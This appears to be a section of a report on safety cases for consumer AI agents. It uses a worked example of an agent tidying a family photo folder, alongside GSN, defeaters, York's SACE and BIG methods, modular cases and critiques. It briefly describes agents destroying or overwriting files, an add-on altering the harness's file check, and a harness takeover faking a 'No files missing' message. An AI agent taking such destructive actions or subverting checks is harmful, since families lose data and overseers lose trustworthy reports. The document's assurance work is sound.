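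| EU AI Act | Yes, for general-purpose models | Mostly transparency, unless the use is high-risk | Usually not | Not for purely personal use |
| US state liability law | Possibly, depending on the state and the claim | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, if the agent harms someone else |
| California's frontier AI law | Only developers of the largest models | No | No | No |
| NIST identity principles | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, if the add-on controls access | No duties |
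| October incident practices | Voluntary | Voluntary, if it trains, tests or deploys highly capable agents | Not addressed | Not addressed at home |

A parent in Europe who buys an agent from one company therefore has somebody to claim against if an update destroys their photographs. If the parent instead combines a volunteer's harness, a hobbyist's free add-on and a non-commercial local model, probably nobody is legally required to fix the fault.

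## What would a safety case for a consumer agent look like?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It is meant to show in advance, for example, that a family is unlikely to lose its photographs, whereas liability law mostly helps the family after the loss.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The regulator sets a goal, and the company has to argue that its own methods meet it. This approach suits technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, which is probably part of its appeal to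 AI developers.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the snapshot contains every photograph in the folder". A restore test on 500 folders could be evidence for it. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, for example that the test folders resemble the ones in people's homes. The context is the folder and software version the claim covers.

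Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in goal structuring notation (GSN). A working group of British safety engineers maintains its rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Claims appear as "goals", and "strategies" explain how a goal divides into smaller ones. Each branch ends in a "solution", which is an item of evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes claim trees as a simplified version. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Written out in words, a small piece of one might look like this:

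- Goal: every original file survives the run.
  - Context: one linked folder on the computer's internal disk.
  - Assumption: nobody else changes the folder during the run.
  - Strategy: consider files inside and outside the folder separately.
    - Goal: files outside the folder don't change.
      - Solution: results of tests in which the agent tries to change them.
    - Goal: the user can restore every file inside the folder.
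      - Solution: results of restore tests.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or the evidence for it, might be wrong. Under the definition published by fortiss, a German research institute, it can challenge any element of the diagram, including an assumption. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) distinguishes three kinds of challenge. For the claim that the snapshot contains every photograph, a rebuttal would be evidence that the claim is false, such as a snapshot with a photograph missing. An undercutting challenge would target the reasoning, perhaps because none of the 500 test folders contained cloud placeholders. An undermining challenge would target the evidence, for example because the program that checked the restored files may have compared only their names.

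### What the York methods add

Researchers at the University of York have developed SACE, a method for writing safety cases for systems that make decisions without direct human control. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight stages. Most resemble the older standards, with hazard analysis followed by requirements, design and verification. The main addition is that the argument has two branches from the start, one for operation inside the operating envelope and one for operation outside it.

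For the second branch, developers have to show that the system detects when it reaches the edge of its envelope, leaves and re-enters the envelope safely, and can keep risk low while outside it. A self-driving car might keep risk low by pulling over. If a cloud service started replacing photographs with placeholders halfway through a job, the folder agent could stop and leave the snapshot in place, whereas Summer Yue's email agent had no such safeguard.

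SACE also marks the points where a reader should ask how confident the developer is, including the list of hazards. For the Family folder, the developer would have to explain why the earlier table of failures is complete enough, perhaps by checking it against the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

The guidance covers only work done before release, deals with one system at a time, and assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. An agent vendor that replaces its model every month would need a separate process for keeping the safety case up to date.

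The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument is broader and connects four parts: the ethics of using the system, the safety of the whole system, the safety of any model trained for a particular purpose, and the safety of any general-purpose model. The ethical part covers who benefits and who bears the risk. With the Family folder, the parent gets a tidy computer, while the children bear much of the risk of a leaked passport scan.

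A medical example shows why Habli and colleagues want these parts connected. A model for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, recommended sudden large changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers traced this hazard to the model's training, added a penalty for large changes, and reduced the figure to 8%. A harness maker that rents a model from another company can't change the model's training. It can trace the deletion of a retouched photograph as far as the model but has to put the remedy in its own software.

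Developers of general-purpose models mostly test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, regardless of setting. Safety engineers treat safety as a property of a system in a particular use, so they need different evidence. Habli and colleagues want both kinds of evidence in one safety case, but acknowledge that safety arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and still need independent scrutiny.

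### A worked case for the Family folder

The safety case below is an illustration based on imaginary installations, and nobody has collected the evidence it would need. Its top claim is that when the parent asks the agent to tidy the folder, the agent does not irrecoverably destroy files the parent wanted to keep.

Two terms need definitions before anyone can test this claim. A file counts as "wanted" until the parent has seen it and agreed to lose it, because the harness can't determine which files the parent wanted. "Irrecoverably" means the parent can't restore the file's contents, name and date from the computer without outside help.

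The operating envelope has five conditions:

- The folder is on a Mac's internal disk and contains no more than 20,000 photographs and documents.
- It contains no cloud placeholders and no links that lead outside.
- The disk has enough free space for the snapshot and the agent's work.
- The agent runs in its own account, without administrator rights or untested add-ons.
- The harness and operating system are versions that the maker has tested together.

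The case then rests on five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Containment: the agent can change files only in the linked folder | The account's permissions; tests that try to change other files through clicks, commands and links | An add-on runs in the parent's account and changes files on the agent's behalf |
| Copy: a complete snapshot exists before the first change, and the agent can't alter it | Restore tests that compare contents; tests with a full disk or a failed snapshot | The operating system deletes the snapshot to free space |
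| Detection: after the run, the harness finds every file whose contents have gone | Code review; tests with overwritten, converted and retouched pictures | The check crashes and the app displays "No files missing" |
| Recovery: a missing file stays available until the parent has seen it and agreed to lose it | Trials with ordinary users; tests that a restored file keeps its name and date | The parent approves a page of 200 tiny pictures without looking |
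| Boundary: the agent stops if a condition of the envelope doesn't hold | Tests that break each condition, before and during a run | A cloud service creates placeholders just after the harness checks for them |

Together these sub-claims support the top claim. Containment protects files outside the folder. If the agent deletes a photograph inside the folder, the hash check reveals the loss and the parent can restore the photograph from the snapshot. The boundary check keeps the agent within the conditions that the maker tested. No sub-claim mentions the model, so it seems the vendor could replace the model without revising the safety case.

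Suppose the vendor wants the whole argument to fail in no more than one run in 2,000. It could allow each of the five sub-claims to fail in one run in 10,000, since the chance that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of their individual chances. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 30,000 tests without a failure for each sub-claim. But that confidence applies to each sub-claim separately, and a 5% chance of being wrong about each could leave only 75% confidence in all five together. To be 95% confident overall, the vendor would need 99% confidence in each, which takes about 46,000 tests without a failure per sub-claim.

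A vendor could automate that many tests for most of the sub-claims, but not for recovery, which depends on people. If 15 participants all handled the missing pictures correctly, the vendor could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 18% of users would get it wrong. If the agent loses a file in one run in 100, and 18% of parents then approve the loss by mistake, a family permanently loses a file in about one run in 550. The model's error rate therefore still matters, because it determines how often the safety case relies on the parent.

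The vendor could reduce this dependence by keeping missing files for a year even after the parent agrees to lose them. This would use some disk space, but it seems much more worthwhile than strengthening the warning.

### The same case for two installations

In the first installation, a company supplies the whole agent. A separate service takes the snapshot, reserves disk space for it and does not start the agent without a snapshot. The app accepts no add-ons, and the company tests every release before sending it out.

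In the second, the parent has installed an open-source harness with the same hash check and runs it in their own administrator account. The parent has enabled shell commands, turned off the prompts, and installed a photo organiser that runs inside the harness. Backups go to an external drive that is always plugged in.

The table assumes that the company has collected the evidence in the worked case and that the evidence was favourable. "Unsupported" means that a sub-claim may be true but nobody has shown it for this installation.

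| Sub-claim | Vendor-managed agent | User-assembled agent | What the parent would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Stands | Fails, because commands can reach all the parent's files | The agent runs in a restricted account |
| Copy | Stands | Unsupported, because the agent may be able to erase the backup | A recent backup restores correctly, and the drive was unplugged during the run |
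| Detection | Stands | Unsupported, because the photo organiser could alter the check | A separate program compared the files |
| Recovery | Stands only as far as the user trials support it | Unsupported | The parent can find and restore a missing picture |
| Boundary | Stands for tested releases | Fails, because nobody has tested this combination | The installation matches a tested one |

The top claim therefore has reasonable support for the first installation and very little for the second. The second agent might still tidy the folder perfectly for years. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group argues that a case which can't establish its top claim is still a success if it makes that clear to people, and this case also shows what to fix.

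The parent could fix a lot in one evening. Copying the folder to an external drive, comparing the copy with the original and unplugging the drive before the run would protect the folder's contents from anything the agent did. A restricted account would protect the rest of the computer. Neither step requires knowing anything about the model. The parent would still have to notice a missing picture before reusing the drive, so a separate comparison program would help.

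### Building the case from parts

Few parents will write a safety case. A modular case is a more practical option, with each party supplying the part it knows about and stating what that part assumes. The working group already recommends something similar for products with several suppliers. Each module has an interface that records what it provides and what it needs from the others. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of small drones, where separate certificates might cover the aircraft, the pilot and the flying conditions.

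For the folder agent, the modules might be:

- The operating-system vendor claims that programs in the agent's account can't change files outside the linked folder, assuming that the account has no administrator rights.
- The harness maker claims that the hash check finds every missing file, assuming that no add-on can alter the check.
- The add-on author claims that the add-on sorts pictures without changing their contents, assuming that the user has installed the exact version the author tested.
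- The user supplies the one fact that no program can work out, which is whether the missing pictures matter.

The model developer has no module because this case assumes the model could propose anything. The developer's test results would still help the harness maker estimate how often the parent will have to deal with a missing file.

Before each run, a program would compare the safety case's assumptions with the actual installation. If they all held, the parent might see "You can restore any file from this run". With the photo organiser installed, the parent might instead see "Not covered: this add-on can change the file check". Such a message is more useful than a certificate on a website because it refers to the parent's own computer and disappears when the configuration changes.

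The check has to measure what it can rather than rely on declarations, because a malicious author could falsely declare that an add-on does not change pictures. The program should therefore query the operating system for what the add-on is able to change. It should also run outside the harness. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the harness, as the February 2026 flaw in OpenClaw allowed, could make the program display a reassuring message.

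A safety case can be unsound even when each of its modules is sound. Suppose the snapshot service works correctly as long as the disk has free space, and the agent works correctly when it converts 10,000 photographs to a larger format. If they run together, they fill the disk, and the operating system deletes the snapshot. The working group warns about components that compete for a shared resource, and recommends a separate argument about how they interact. The harness maker is the obvious candidate to write that argument, although one who is a volunteer may reasonably refuse.

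Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because decisions at one stage of an AI system's development affect all the others. This objection is weaker for the file check, a short program that an engineer can test by itself, than for a model, where the effect of one training stage is hard to isolate.

The working group suggests keeping the modules' version numbers in a single index so that frequent updates are easier to manage. If every module named the exact version of every other module, one update would force changes to all of them. With the single index, an update would require revising the index and reviewing the affected assumptions, but the other modules could stay the same.

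### Does writing a safety case make anything safer?

People who write safety cases usually want the system to pass. Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan criticised safety cases for tending to reach the conclusion that the customer or designer wanted. This is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. A vendor might spend weeks investigating a report of a lost file, hoping to blame the user, yet accept 3,000 clean runs without checking whether the test could detect a missing file.

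Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, has proposed that certification should try to show that a system is unsafe. The working group thinks this could replace one bias with another, and would prefer a case that argues both sides. For the Family folder, a second engineer could spend a week trying to make the agent permanently destroy a photograph. The safety case would include whatever the engineer found, alongside the runs without failures.

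A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody uses. Supporters usually reply that the report is only a record, and that the benefit comes from thinking about risk throughout a system's life. They may be right, but this makes the method hard to test, since they can blame any failure on people's attitudes. Habli and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that little robust evidence shows safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible. For a consumer agent, linking the claim to a check on the computer would at least keep the document from describing protections that the user switched off months ago.

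Feakins and colleagues criticise many of the safety cases that AI researchers have written since 2024 for concentrating on the moment of release and arguing that a model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, base their argument on decisions made throughout design, with testing as one part of it. In one published AI safety case, the researchers claimed that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and gave evidence, but they didn't explain how the evidence supported the claim.

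A consumer vendor could easily make the mistake of supporting the claim "the agent doesn't destroy files" with a high score on OSWorld 2.0, which doesn't measure whether the agent destroys files. A sounder case would include the decision to deny the agent permission to delete files, and explain why the tests resemble home use.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases, because writing them makes people reason worse. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. The disagreement seems partly to be about whether the evidence or the conclusion comes first. A team that chooses its conclusion before looking for support has the problem Greenblatt describes, whatever notation it uses.

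Feakins and colleagues' example is less persuasive than their criticism. It uses GSN to set out an argument about deception and weapons, but many of the results are placeholders such as "X%", so it shows only what a case might look like. Habli co-authored SACE, the BIG Argument and this critique, so agreement among the three is not independent support for the York approach.

### Defeater cards and independent review

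Gohar and colleagues propose a standard form for recording doubts. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, and organised their card around six questions. They found that several published defeaters amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". A card for the photo organiser might read:

- What: the organiser could alter the list of original files, so detection might miss a loss.
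- Why: it runs inside the harness. The effect is severe because a damaged folder would look untouched.
- Who: a reviewer who knows the harness's code raised the problem.
- When: it applies whenever the add-on is on, and needs another look after each update.
- Where: it affects any installation that lets add-ons run inside the harness.
- How: a separate program should keep the list. A bug in that program would remain a risk.

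The form makes weak reasoning easier to spot because it puts the cause of a failure and its remedy on the same page. In one of the paper's own examples, a card about a drone's collision-avoidance system lists radar clutter as one cause of missed obstacles, but the proposed fix only keeps the camera from pointing towards the sun.

Cards don't stop a company from recording thirty trivial doubts and leaving out the serious one, a practice Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking". They have not yet tested the cards with users.

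An independent reviewer is the more direct remedy. The working group suggests that assessors, customers or regulators could build their own counter-argument. It also recommends working through a fixed list of prompts for each part of the case, so that the review has an end. The reviewer needs access to the raw results and permission to publish an unfavourable conclusion, because a report that the vendor can suppress is little more than advice to the vendor.

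Reviewing every home installation would cost too much. A modular case would make some review affordable, since one review of the file check could cover everyone who runs that version. A parent with an unusual add-on would still have to get it reviewed, remove it, or run the agent without the claim.
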